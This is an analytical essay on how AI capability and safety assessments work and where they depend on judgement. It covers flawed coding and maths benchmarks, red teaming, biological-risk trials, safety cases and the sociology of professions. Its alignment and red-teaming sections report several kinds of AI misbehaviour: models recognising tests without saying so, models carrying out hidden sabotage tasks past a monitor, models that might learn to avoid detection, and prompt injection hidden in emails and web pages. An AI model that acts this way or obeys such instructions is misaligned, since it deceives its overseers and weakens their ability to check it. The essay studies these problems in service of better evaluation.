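SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model a real problem from an open-source software project and runs hidden tests on the code the model writes. The project's developers wrote those tests to check one particular fix, so the tests may reject other fixes that work. OpenAI tried to remove tasks with this flaw in 2024. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 as "SWE-bench Verified".

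In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that the review had missed many flawed tasks. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six software engineers examine each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of these tasks. One task, for example, fails any solution that lacks a function called "get_annotation", a name not given in the problem description.

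OpenAI chose these tasks because a model kept failing them, so the 59.4 percent does not apply to the whole benchmark. That share is about 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the 500, and there may be more among the 362 that OpenAI did not audit. If those 82 tasks were impossible, a flawless programmer would score about 84 percent. The best models had reached 80.9 percent, so there was little real progress left to measure.

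Some models had also been trained on the answers. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning included details from later release notes for the software. A model could therefore gain points on a faulty task by having memorised it.

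OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 of the flagged tasks broken, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and this second review found 249 broken, or 34.1 percent. Both reviews covered the same 286 tasks, so they disagreed about what counts as broken in at least 49 cases.

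Overly strict tests lower scores by rejecting correct work, while tests with poor coverage raise them by accepting incomplete work, so a reader can't correct for the errors by adding a few points to every score. The two reviews differed most on poor coverage, which engineers named as the main problem in 9.4 percent of all tasks, compared with 4.1 percent for the agents. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

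A benchmark can contain many errors even when specialists write its questions from scratch. Epoch AI developed FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, with more than 60 mathematicians. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released a corrected version in June, after a human review. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports errors in 42 percent of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

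The web agency Digital Applied reports in *FrontierMath v2* (2026) that scores rose after the correction and that the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. If so, the errors mattered little to anyone who only wanted to know which model was best. They would matter much more to a company checking whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, because that depends on the score itself.

In all three audits, an organisation found fault with a benchmark that it had made or recommended. This makes the findings more credible, even though an AI developer has some interest in blaming its models' failures on the test. Epoch also discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

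### Why safety tests are harder to check

Errors in capability tests can lead directly to errors in safety claims. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, wrote in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it would track the benchmark partly to "ground AI safety discussions". OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases. If a developer argues that its model is too weak to be dangerous, a test that rejects correct answers makes the argument look stronger than it is.

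Errors are harder to prove in tests of safety in the narrower sense, such as whether a chatbot's reply to a suicidal user is harmful. An engineer can show that a coding test is wrong by writing a working program that fails it, and a mathematician can recheck a calculation. An auditor who disagrees with the label on the chatbot's reply usually has no equivalent proof, so the audit may only replace one panel's opinion with another's.

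Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, asked people who build safety benchmarks how they deal with this and other problems. They held five semi-structured interviews of about an hour each between November 2025 and January 2026, then coded the transcripts for common themes. Four of the five interviewees worked in industry at the time. Their benchmarks covered subjects such as mental health, bias and toxicity.

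One interviewee had asked clinical experts to label conversations about mental health and found that even psychiatrists struggled to agree on what was harmful. He organised group discussions and several rounds of labelling to bring them closer to agreement. Another saw disagreement as a real feature of safety, because people in different parts of the world recognise different stereotypes, and thought a benchmark should represent the whole range of views. These two developers could label the same replies and publish quite different scores.

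Benchmark makers can also leave out the cases on which raters disagree. According to Li and colleagues, 94 percent of the safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed disclosed some uncertainty about their labels, often by excluding borderline items that fell below a minimum level of agreement. Excluding these items makes the scoring more reliable but also makes the test easier. A model could score 98 percent on the clear cases and still handle the borderline ones badly, and those may be where users most need it to do well.

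The interviewees hoped people would use safety benchmarks to measure progress, compare models and hold developers to account. Yet they did not know whether anyone used their benchmarks in these ways, and those in industry relied on red teaming, user logs and user feedback for their own safety evaluations rather than on published benchmarks. One interviewee said it was unclear what followed from a good or bad score, except that a company could call its product "okay".

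Only one of the five interviewees regularly updated his benchmark, and he estimated an expiry date for each dataset he published. The others had not updated theirs since publication and did not plan to, mostly because updates took time and money and brought little reward. The interviewees knew that harmful content changes. One mentioned the recent spread of bad advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic, which an older misinformation benchmark would not contain.

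The study included only five people, recruited mainly through the researchers' own contacts and social media, so it cannot show how common any of this is. But it does give a plausible reason why safety benchmarks become outdated without anyone saying so. It would be useful to know how many of the benchmarks that companies still report have a maintainer.

A model can score better on a safety test because it misbehaves less or because it has learned to avoid detection. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model's misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR says it could become more concerned if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. Testers therefore need other evidence, including access to the developer's internal systems, to tell why the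 rate of observed misbehaviour fell.

### Are benchmarks being treated as standards?

If a score contains this many judgements, it matters who made them and how. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) argues that companies and governments talk about AI evaluations as if they were standards, which gives the evaluations unearned authority. The paper uses NIST's definition of a standard as an "agreed-upon way to carry out a technical process", which experts in the subject develop and a recognised body typically approves. Bodies such as ISO have voting rules, requirements for balanced representation and procedures for handling objections.

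Abdu and Jacobs say that in other industries, people first agree on a standard and then use evaluations to check whether a product meets it. In AI, the evaluation comes first and takes the standard's place. Its makers decide which harms count and whose cultural norms apply, often without consulting experts on those harms or the people affected. Because there is little agreement on which evaluation suits which purpose, companies can pick the evaluations that favour them. A company that publishes evaluations on child safety or elections also presents itself as an expert on those subjects.

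This argument seems right about most benchmarks, but the contrast is not so sharp. Abdu and Jacobs note that private firms have set standards through small consortia since around the 1980s, and that industry has often had too much influence over standard-setting. MLCommons' open working group for AILuminate was also at least partly a consensus process. Abdu and Jacobs do not think that making evaluations more like standards would be enough. They want goals to be agreed before the tests are designed, and procedures that represent the public interest in both.

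A defender of benchmarks could reply that every measurement involves choices, and that a choice matters much less if testers disclose it and apply it consistently. METR normally counts cheating as failure. Readers who disagree with this rule can still compare models measured under it, and they can see what their preferred rule would give because METR also published results under the alternatives. If METR had reported only the 11.3-hour figure without disclosing the rule, readers could not have known what choice to dispute.

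The dispute over ARC-AGI-3 supports this reply. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objected to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. When OpenAI reran the public games with both settings changed, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI obviously wanted a higher score, but ARC Prize's harness and game logs were public, so others could judge the complaint on its merits. ARC Prize still defends its Standard harness as the fairest way to compare companies. By September it was publishing results from both harnesses and had promised to label each one.

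This reply has limits. Testers can only disclose choices they know they have made, and OpenAI took eighteen months to report the flaws in its own SWE-bench Verified. Disclosure can also damage a test, because models may be trained on what its makers publish. FrontierMath's makers kept nearly all of its problems private for this reason, so few outsiders could have found the errors. Finally, OpenAI had the staff and computing power to rerun ARC-AGI-3, whereas a parents' group that objected to the labels in a child-safety benchmark might be able to read them but would have no vote on changing them. Abdu and Jacobs think such a vote is the part of a standard that is missing.

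## Which assessments still depend on expert judgement, and why?

Benchmark designers make most of their judgements before anyone runs the test. In other assessments, someone still has to weigh the evidence after the results are in, and AI developers now make some of their most important safety decisions this way. For example, when Anthropic (2026) released Claude Opus 4.6, it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that the model could not replace a junior researcher.

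Assessors rely on judgement for at least four reasons. A valid test may not exist yet. An attacker, or the AI system itself, may adapt to the test. The harm may be unprecedented, leaving no past cases from which to estimate its likelihood. The decision may involve trading one value against another, such as safety against access to a useful tool. More than one of these reasons often applies to the same assessment, but we separate them because research can do much more about some than about others.

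### What research could change

Research can help most where the only problem is that no good test exists yet. Nobody has a good way to measure whether a model could carry out a month of research without supervision, but nothing in principle prevents someone from building a test for this. The test would probably be slow and expensive to run, since realistic evaluations often need many qualified participants or a lot of computing power, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. It might also not stay useful for long, because models soon become too capable for existing tests to measure.

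Adaptation is harder to deal with. An attacker who learns which attacks a company tests for can try something else, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Researchers can keep the test items secret, replace them often, or build automated attackers that adapt too. These measures keep a test useful for longer, but they can't show that the next attacker will do no better than those already tested.

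Estimating the risk of an unprecedented harm depends on expert judgement because research can't supply past cases to estimate it from. Insurers can estimate the risk of house fires from past fires, but nobody has a record of catastrophes caused by AI systems escaping human control. Researchers can break such an event into smaller steps, measure the steps for which they have data, and learn from near misses. They still have to judge whether they have thought of all the steps and whether the near misses resemble an actual catastrophe.

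No experiment can settle a conflict of values. Two people may agree that releasing a model would speed up medical research and slightly raise the chance of an attack, and agree on the size of both effects, yet disagree about whether to release it. They can learn from research what they would be giving up. A legislature could make the judgement instead, by writing a rule, so that company staff no longer had to judge each case.

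One way to tell these reasons apart is to ask what would settle a disagreement between two experts. If a better experiment would settle it, the problem is a missing test. If the experiment would help only until attackers learned about it, the problem is adaptation. If only the disaster itself would settle it, the experts lack a precedent. If they would still disagree even with all the facts, they disagree about values.

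### Threat modelling

In cybersecurity, threat modelling traditionally means taking an attacker's view of a computer system to find out what could go wrong with it. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in AI safety, the term sometimes means examining how the AI system itself could threaten the rest of society. Developers use this second kind when deciding which dangerous abilities to test for.

AI developers can borrow several methods from older industries. Nuclear engineers use fault trees, which trace an accident back to its possible causes, and event trees, which trace a fault forward to its possible consequences. Other methods structure brainstorming. In a hazard and operability study, for instance, a team applies words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each step of a process. A team studying online fraud might ask what would happen if criminals could send more messages or needed less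 skill to write them.

Some researchers also try to put numbers on the result. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method that picks representative scenarios, splits each into a sequence of events, and estimates how often each event would happen without AI. They then use benchmarks and other indicators to estimate how AI changes those numbers, and combine the results into an overall estimate of risk. They have applied the method to nine models of cyber risk.

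A simplified ransomware example, with invented numbers, shows where judgement is needed. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to infect small firms by email. Someone opens the attachment in 5 percent of attempts, the malware gets past the firm's defences in 30 percent of those cases, and the firm then loses money 20 percent of the time. This gives three successful attacks a year (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.2). If each attack costs $100,000, the yearly loss is $300,000.

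Now suppose AI makes the emails more convincing, so that people open 10 percent of the attachments, and makes each attempt cheaper, so that criminals try more often. The expected loss is $900,000 if they make 1,500 attempts and $6 million if they make 10,000. The harm added by AI is therefore either $600,000 or $5.7 million, depending on how many attempts they make. A study with human participants could estimate how many people open the attachment, but no test of the model can show how many more attempts criminals would make. That depends on their resources, their other options and how much they fear arrest.

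A regulator could standardise much of this work by requiring developers to cover a list of scenarios, state a baseline without AI and give a source for every estimate. But it couldn't score the resulting threat model, because there is no list of future attacks to check it against. Databases of past AI incidents are a poor substitute, since most rely on voluntary reports and may contain the incidents that got the most attention rather than the most likely or severe ones. Published lists of risks help people notice risks they would otherwise miss, but they can also seem more complete than they are.

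Threat modellers also get little feedback. If a predicted attack doesn't happen, the prediction may have been wrong, the defences may have worked, or the attackers may not have tried yet. More data would help with common crimes such as fraud. For rare and severe harms, threat modellers have to rely on expert estimates, and Ziosi and colleagues consider the limits of this approach underexplored for frontier AI. They also warn that a numerical risk score can give a false sense of precision, which seems a real danger in the ransomware example if someone reports only one of the two totals.

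### Red teaming

Microsoft's 2025 report on red teaming 100 generative AI products distinguishes red teaming from safety benchmarking. In practice the two overlap, because once a red team finds a working attack, anyone can turn it into a test item for the next model.

In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that much of what is now called red teaming belongs with benchmarks, because developers could structure and automate it with methods that cybersecurity teams already use. They want to keep the term for a broader exercise in critical thinking, which goes back to the war games of the Prussian army. Such a red team would start before developers build the system and ask whether the problem needs AI at all. Later it would examine the data, the user interface and the company's incentives as well as the model.

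Automated tests have become quite good at the narrower job. Many AI agents read emails and web pages, where attackers can hide instructions that turn an agent against its user. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) reports results from an attack program that the security company Gray Swan trained against earlier Claude models. The program made 200 attempts against Claude Haiku 5.5 in each of 54 scenarios, and fewer than one in 1,000 succeeded. Against the older Claude Haiku 4.5, 58 percent of its attempts on coding tasks succeeded.

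This is strong evidence that Haiku 5.5 resists attacks that worked on its predecessors. It is weaker evidence that the model would resist an attacker who practises on it directly, because the program had learned from other models. Gray Swan could retrain the program to give its customers a better test. But there would still be a gap between the attacks the program had learned and the ones a determined person might invent, and a developer has to judge how large it is.

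Someone also has to decide which failures matter, and the decision depends on who is on the team. Majumdar and colleagues cite research showing that most red teamers drawn from a company's own staff have limited knowledge of linguistic, social, historical, legal or ethical questions. They also note that there is no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of AI red teaming. A company can therefore report that it red-teamed a model whether it paid specialists for two months or asked its engineers to spend an afternoon on it.

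How a company treats its red team also matters. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people who did red teaming or closely related work in China, including technology company staff, contractors, product managers and university researchers. More than half had under a year of red-teaming experience, and only two were women. Ren and colleagues found that red teams rarely took a user-centred approach and that subtler risks to vulnerable users often went unnoticed until after release. They attribute these problems partly to organisational resistance and inertia.

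A small sample recruited through social networks can't show how common these problems are, and practice may differ in other countries. But the study suggests that much of the seemingly unavoidable judgement in red teaming comes from a lack of guidance, which companies could supply. They could agree on how to record who took part, what access testers had, how long they worked and what happened to their findings. Failing to find flaws still wouldn't prove that a model is safe, but readers would know how thorough the search had been.

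### Biological risk

Two kinds of study have given apparently conflicting answers about whether AI could help people cause biological harm. Models have outscored human experts on a test of virology knowledge. But in a randomised laboratory trial with 153 novices, those who had help from AI did not differ significantly on the main endpoint from those who did not.

The studies are compatible because they measure different things. A knowledge test has fixed questions and an answer key, so it is easy to repeat for every new model, but it measures the model alone. A randomised trial measures what people achieve with the model's help. Participants are randomly assigned to receive that help, so researchers can attribute a difference between the groups to the AI. Even with this help, novices may not know what to ask, may miss wrong answers, and may lack the manual skill to carry out good advice.

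A result of "no significant difference" also does not rule out a fairly large effect. Suppose a trial of this size divides people evenly and 5 percent of those without AI complete the task. By a standard calculation, AI would have to raise the success rate to about 20 percent for the trial to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. The trial could easily miss a doubling from 5 to 10 percent, which might matter a great deal if many people had access to the model. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and later ones are considerably more capable.

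Anthropic's evidence on Claude Opus 4.6 was similarly mixed. Outside partners had helped it set thresholds for six computational biology tasks, and a model that scored below them would be too weak to cause concern. Opus 4.6 was the first Anthropic model to exceed the lower threshold on all six. But in a trial of how much it helped experts, it was slightly less useful than its predecessor, and participants' plans still contained critical errors. Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross its higher threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

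Anthropic acknowledged that it had a limited understanding of who might attempt such an attack, which abilities they would need and how those abilities would translate into real risk, partly because it lacked access to restricted information. Larger trials with current models would reduce some of this uncertainty, and governments could share more of what they know about likely attackers. But nobody can ethically run the experiment that would measure the harm directly, so someone will always have to judge how well a harmless substitute represents it.

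Developers also have to decide when an expensive trial is worth running. Anthropic assessed the biological risk of Claude Haiku 5.5 using only automated tests because the model was not at the frontier. This is a sensible way to save experts' time if models that are weaker overall are also weaker at the dangerous tasks. That is usually a fair assumption, but Haiku 5.5 did better than two more powerful Anthropic models on one part of one test, which involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences.

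### Alignment

A model is aligned if it behaves as its developers and users intend. Testers can measure this by putting the model in situations where it could lie, cheat or exceed its permissions and counting how often it does. The counting is easy to standardise, but a low count might be weak evidence of alignment if the model can detect the test.

Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned less often than its predecessor that it might be in a test. But Anthropic's further analysis suggested that the model could often distinguish tests from real use without saying so, according to a passage of the system card quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The blogger agreed with Anthropic that this was not yet distorting the results much, but predicted that later models would recognise tests better and mention it less.

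Passing a test is weaker evidence that a model is sound if a flawed model could recognise the test. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a model has a serious hidden flaw, and that a sound model would pass a certain test 99 percent of the time. If a flawed model could not recognise the test and would pass only 10 percent of the time, a pass reduces the chance of a flaw to about 0.5 percent. If a flawed model would recognise the test and pass 95 percent of the time, a pass reduces the chance only to about 4.8 percent. The assessor has to judge which case is more realistic, and running the same test again won't show that.

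Testers also have to work out why a model got a good score. Anthropic tests whether its models can secretly carry out a harmful side task while a monitoring program watches. In one test where the monitor could not read the models' reasoning, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 49 percent of the time and Haiku 5.5 only 6 percent. Anthropic attributes the lower figure partly to the monitor catching most of Haiku 5.5's attempts and partly to the model often declining to try. A model that declined might try in another situation, so a developer that plans to use the same monitor after release should find the monitor's success more reassuring than the model's refusals.

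Tests can fall short because they are shorter or simpler than real work, even when the model isn't deceiving anyone. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that some of its staff began using a model built for long tasks and saw new kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and found that improving the model's results on these tests also made it behave more safely in real use.

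This is a good example of experts' observations becoming a benchmark, and alignment research will probably produce many more. But OpenAI could write the new tests only after seeing the failures, so the tests are better for preventing repeats of those failures than for predicting new ones. Researchers might also find ways to examine a model's internals and tell whether it is behaving differently because it has recognised a test. Until they have a method that others can check, assessors have to combine test results with what they know about the model's training and its behaviour in use.

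Anthropic gives its overall conclusion about alignment as a verbal rating. In August 2026, the company raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Most people would agree that the incidents called for some change, but there is no published formula for how many incidents should move the rating from "very low" to "low".

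### Capability thresholds when the tests run out

Developers originally hoped to use fixed tests to determine when a model needed stronger safeguards. In the version of Anthropic's safety policy that applied to Claude Opus 4.6, one threshold for these safeguards was the ability to do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. Anthropic had built tests that any model plausibly able to do this job would pass, so a model that failed them was clearly below the threshold.

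Opus 4.6 passed most of them. In one test, it had to make low-level code run faster, and Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold speedup would take a human expert about 40 hours. The model achieved a 190-fold speedup with Anthropic's standard software and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental version. Anthropic concluded that most of its automated tests in this area could no longer rule anything out.

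The model fell short on a few tests. On a set of 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, it solved an average of 21.24, just below the threshold of 22.5. But OpenAI's later audit found serious flaws in many of the benchmark's harder tasks, so the shortfall may be due more to the test than to the model's ability. Even a score well above the threshold would not show that a model could do a researcher's job, which involves choosing what to work on and keeping a project going for weeks.

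Anthropic therefore asked 16 members of its technical staff whether the model had a better than 50 percent chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and supporting software. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers. It reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection, and it gave the final result as 0 out of 16.

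That figure was slightly wrong. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), one of the five never directly answered the question, so it is more accurate to say that 15 people put the chance below 50 percent and one person's answer was unclear. METR also criticised Anthropic for following up only with people whose answers implied higher risk, since employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation.

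A more serious weakness was that the lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as less than a 50 percent chance. Someone who thought the chance was 1 percent had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 45 percent, and that difference could easily change the right decision. Suppose applying safeguards would do 1 unit of harm but prevent 20 units if the model had crossed the threshold. The safeguards would then be worth applying whenever the chance of a crossing was above 5 percent, and the survey could not show whether the staff put the chance above or below that level.

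The survey did collect some useful information. Staff said that the model lacked taste in finding simple solutions, had trouble revising its plans and lost track of context in large codebases. They estimated that it raised their productivity by 30 to 700 percent, with a median of 100 percent. Anthropic deliberately included people who were not heavy users, because heavy users' work may be unusually easy to automate, but light users know less about what the model can do. A larger sample and finer answer options would improve such a survey, but someone would still have to decide whose opinion should count most.

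Anthropic had not decided in advance how many positive answers would count as crossing the threshold, and its chief executive and the officer responsible for its safety policy made the final decision. They concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it but described the model as being in a "gray zone". As a precaution, Anthropic published the sabotage risk report that its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. This was a sensible response to the uncertainty because it meant that less depended on whether 16 people had guessed correctly.

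Later decisions have followed a similar pattern. Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers, and that it did not cross the threshold for dramatically accelerating AI research. In September 2026, Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 did not cross the threshold either. It then used a benchmark, its combined capability index, to extend that judgement to the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5, which scored 167.93 against 169.12 for Opus 5.5. This saves a lot of work, but if the judgement about Opus 5.5 was wrong, the one about Sonnet 5.5 may be wrong too.

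OpenAI faced the same kind of uncertainty in August 2026, when it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the level of cyber ability that calls for the strictest safeguards in its safety framework. That month it also paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs to assess models' behaviour and check its safeguards.

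When tests cannot rule out that a model is above the threshold, the decision to apply safeguards depends on where the burden of proof lies. Weak tests lead to more caution if a developer applies safeguards unless it can show that the model is below the threshold, and to less if it applies them only after showing that the model is above it. Better tests would make the burden of proof matter less often, but choosing where to place it is partly a question of values, because it depends on how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to hold back a safe one.

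### Safety cases

In a safety case, a developer has to show how its evidence supports its conclusion. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report makes this kind of argument, although Anthropic doesn't call it a safety case. The report concludes that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. This conclusion rests on the claim that the model cannot fully automate AI research, for which the main evidence is the staff survey. The report connects this claim to the conclusion by arguing that AI research is an early warning sign, so a model that can't automate it probably can't automate other dangerous research either.

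Setting out the argument this way makes it much easier to criticise. METR thought the early-warning claim was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it, since a model might in theory become dangerous in biology first. It also pointed out that a model could greatly speed up AI research without fully automating it, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. A larger survey would not answer either objection, because neither is about the survey.

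Small doubts about each step of an argument can add up. If an assessor is 90 percent confident in each of four steps, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. The conclusion could still be true for some other reason, but the argument supports it much less than any single step suggests. The 90 percent figures are judgements, so the calculation is mainly useful for finding the step that most needs better evidence.

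A regulator could standardise the format of a safety case and require developers to include certain kinds of evidence and list the most important objections. Research can strengthen individual steps, for instance by replacing a survey with a valid test of research ability. But research is less likely to produce a rule for deciding when a whole argument is good enough, because each case combines different kinds of evidence and someone has to notice what is missing.

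The final step is a choice about acceptable risk. Anthropic's Risk Report includes a "risk-benefit determination" and discusses the benefits of Anthropic operating as a leading AI company. A reader could accept every technical claim in such a report and still give those benefits less weight than Anthropic does. Cost–benefit analysis doesn't easily resolve this disagreement because, according to Ziosi and colleagues, it is poorly suited to decisions with high uncertainty and harms that are hard to quantify.

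### Can a model be safe by itself?

A safety case covers a system only "in a given context", as Feakins and colleagues put it. This limit matters because many safety researchers hold that a model is safe or unsafe only in relation to how people use it.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They draw on systems safety, a field that grew out of the study of accidents in complex technology. Its central idea is that safety emerges from how the parts of a system interact, so an accident can happen even when every part works as specified. Kroll and colleagues count people, procedures and commercial incentives among the parts, so they regard a benchmark score as a fact about one component. In their view, good components are necessary but don't establish that the system is safe.

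One of their examples is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem was acceptable because it had performed well in a military aircraft. But the 737 MAX version had important differences that pilots were not told about, and a series of fatal accidents followed. The military record, though accurate, was poor evidence about the same kind of component in a different aircraft with different crews.

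In another example, American healthcare providers used a model to choose patients for extra care. The model used each patient's healthcare costs as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients had lower costs than equally ill white patients, so the model underestimated their needs. Predicting costs more accurately would not have solved this. Someone had to know how the health system worked to see that cost was the wrong thing to predict.

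The argument is a convincing warning against calling a model safe because it did well on a benchmark, but testing the model is still useful. If a model clearly can't write working malware, even with the best available tools, a company can rule out a class of harms without studying every possible user. It can't do this for a capable model, because the outcome depends on who has access, what the model can connect to and who is watching. The speed-up test for Opus 4.6 suggests some caution even about weak results, since different supporting software more than doubled the best score.

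Model-level tests are also useful when nobody knows how a model will be used. Once a developer makes a model downloadable, people can build it into systems the developer has never heard of. Kroll and colleagues therefore go too far when they reject questions about risk "from AI" itself, because a regulator would reasonably want to know what a downloadable model can do before anyone has built anything with it.

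Research could bring more of the context into standard tests, for example by studying groups of users or several AI agents working together. Developers can also monitor real use and compare it with their predictions. But a test must fix its conditions to be repeatable, and real conditions change as people find new uses for a model, so someone has to judge whether an old result still applies.

### Where the judgement lies in each assessment

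The table below lists the main reasons for each assessment, with the four reasons labelled "missing test", "adaptation", "no precedent" and "values". Some of the entries are debatable.

| Assessment | What people can fix in advance | What someone has to judge | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking exercises | Tasks, tools, number of attempts, scoring | Whether success carries over to real, defended networks | Missing test |
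| Threat modelling | Required scenarios, format, baseline without AI | Which attacks are plausible and what attackers would do | No precedent, adaptation |
| Red teaming | Access, time, known attacks, reporting | Where to look and which failures matter | Adaptation, missing test |
| Resistance to hidden instructions | Scenarios, attack program, number of attempts | How much better a new attacker would do | Adaptation |
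| Biological knowledge test | Questions, answer key, expert comparison | Whether knowledge would help someone in practice | Missing test |
| Trial of AI help in a laboratory | Random assignment, tasks, main endpoint | Whether results apply to newer models and real attackers | Missing test, no precedent |
| Alignment tests | Situations, definitions of bad behaviour, scoring | Whether the model behaves the same way outside tests | Adaptation, missing test |
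| Threshold for automating research | Threshold wording, survey questions, required tests | Whether the model could do the whole job | Missing test, values |
| Safety case | Structure, required evidence, list of objections | Whether the argument is complete and strong enough | No precedent, values |
| Safety of a system in use | Monitoring, incident reports, dates for review | Whether old evidence still fits new uses | Adaptation, no precedent |
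| Decision to release | Who decides, what they must consider, fixed limits | How much risk the benefits justify | Values |

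## How does the sociology of professions explain the line between rules and judgement?

Assessments can require judgement because no test exists, an opponent adapts, there is no precedent or values conflict. These reasons all concern the work itself, but sociologists who study the professions add one that has more to do with the experts. An occupation loses much of its value if anyone can do its work from a manual, so its members benefit when people believe that no manual would be enough. That belief may well be true, but they would benefit from it even if it were false.

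The sociology of professions studies how occupations such as medicine, law and accounting come to control certain kinds of work. Its best-known ideas about rules and judgement date from the 1960s to the 1990s, and much of the evidence for them comes from medicine.

### The ratio of indeterminacy to technicality

Jamous and Peloille (1970), in *Professions or Self-Perpetuating Systems?*, studied the reform of French teaching hospitals. Senior clinicians had long dominated these hospitals. They prized an experienced doctor's bedside skill and chose their own successors. Researchers trained in laboratory science had much less power, even though medicine increasingly relied on their results.

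Jamous and Peloille explained how the clinicians kept their position for so long by comparing two parts of any occupation's work. Technicality is the part that people can master and pass on as rules. Indeterminacy is the part that rules don't capture and that people attribute to the personal qualities of whoever does the work. Kroezen, van Dijk and colleagues (2013), in *Knowledge Claims, Jurisdictional Control and Professional Status*, illustrate the difference with prescribing. A doctor who follows a protocol relies on technical knowledge, while one who prescribes for a frail old person with several illnesses relies largely on judgement.

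Jamous and Peloille argued that an occupation keeps its autonomy by keeping the ratio of indeterminacy to technicality high. Only its members can then tell good work from bad, and they decide who may join because only they can recognise the talent that the work supposedly needs. If the ratio falls, a ministry can write down what the work requires, a school can teach it to other people, and a manager can check whether they did it properly.

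Nobody measures this ratio in practice, but a made-up example shows why more technical knowledge doesn't always leave less room for judgement. Suppose reading a heart scan involves ten decisions and a handbook covers four of them, so the ratio is 6 to 4. A better handbook covers eight, which lowers the ratio to 2 to 8, and a technician could now do most of the work. But if better scans also reveal previously invisible abnormalities, doctors may face six new decisions that no handbook covers, and the ratio rises to 8 to 8.

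Members of a profession may also disagree about how much technicality they want. Chauvenet (1973) wrote in *Idéologies et statuts professionnels chez les médecins hospitaliers* that hospital doctors had come to depend on technical systems and on colleagues in other specialties, which gave some doctors more power than others. Administrators' attempts to rationalise the hospital tended to make these inequalities permanent. A rule that takes discretion away from one specialty may therefore suit another.

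A very high ratio can also be a problem. Wilensky's *The Professionalization of Everyone?* (1964) had already suggested that the best knowledge base for a profession is neither too vague nor too precise. People will think they can do an occupation's work themselves if its vocabulary sounds familiar to everyone, and most of them will be able to if its knowledge is narrow enough to learn as a set of rules. Kroezen and colleagues add that a group which relies entirely on claims of special talent may fail to convince anybody, and invites other groups to claim the same talent or a better one.

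### Diagnosis, inference and treatment

In *The System of Professions*, Abbott (1988) develops these ideas into a fuller theory of how occupations win and lose work. He describes professional work as diagnosis, inference and treatment.

In diagnosis, a professional gathers information about a client and matches it to a category that the profession recognises. In treatment, she does what the profession prescribes for that category. Sometimes the diagnosis determines the treatment. If a test shows that a healthy adult has a common throat infection, the doctor can look up the usual antibiotic. But if the patient is 85, has failing kidneys and is allergic to that antibiotic, the doctor has to work out which of several imperfect treatments would do the least harm. Abbott calls this reasoning inference, and professionals need it when the link between diagnosis and treatment is unclear.

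Abbott defines professions as exclusive groups "applying somewhat abstract knowledge to particular cases". Abstract knowledge makes inference possible. For example, a doctor who knows how kidneys clear a drug can reason about a patient whom no protocol describes. Abstract knowledge also helps a profession take over new problems by redefining them. A drinker's behaviour could be described as a sin, a crime or an illness, and people call a priest, a police officer or a doctor depending on which description they accept. Abbott thinks some descriptions are better than others, because alcoholism has objective features that make some treatments fail and so limit what a profession can plausibly claim.

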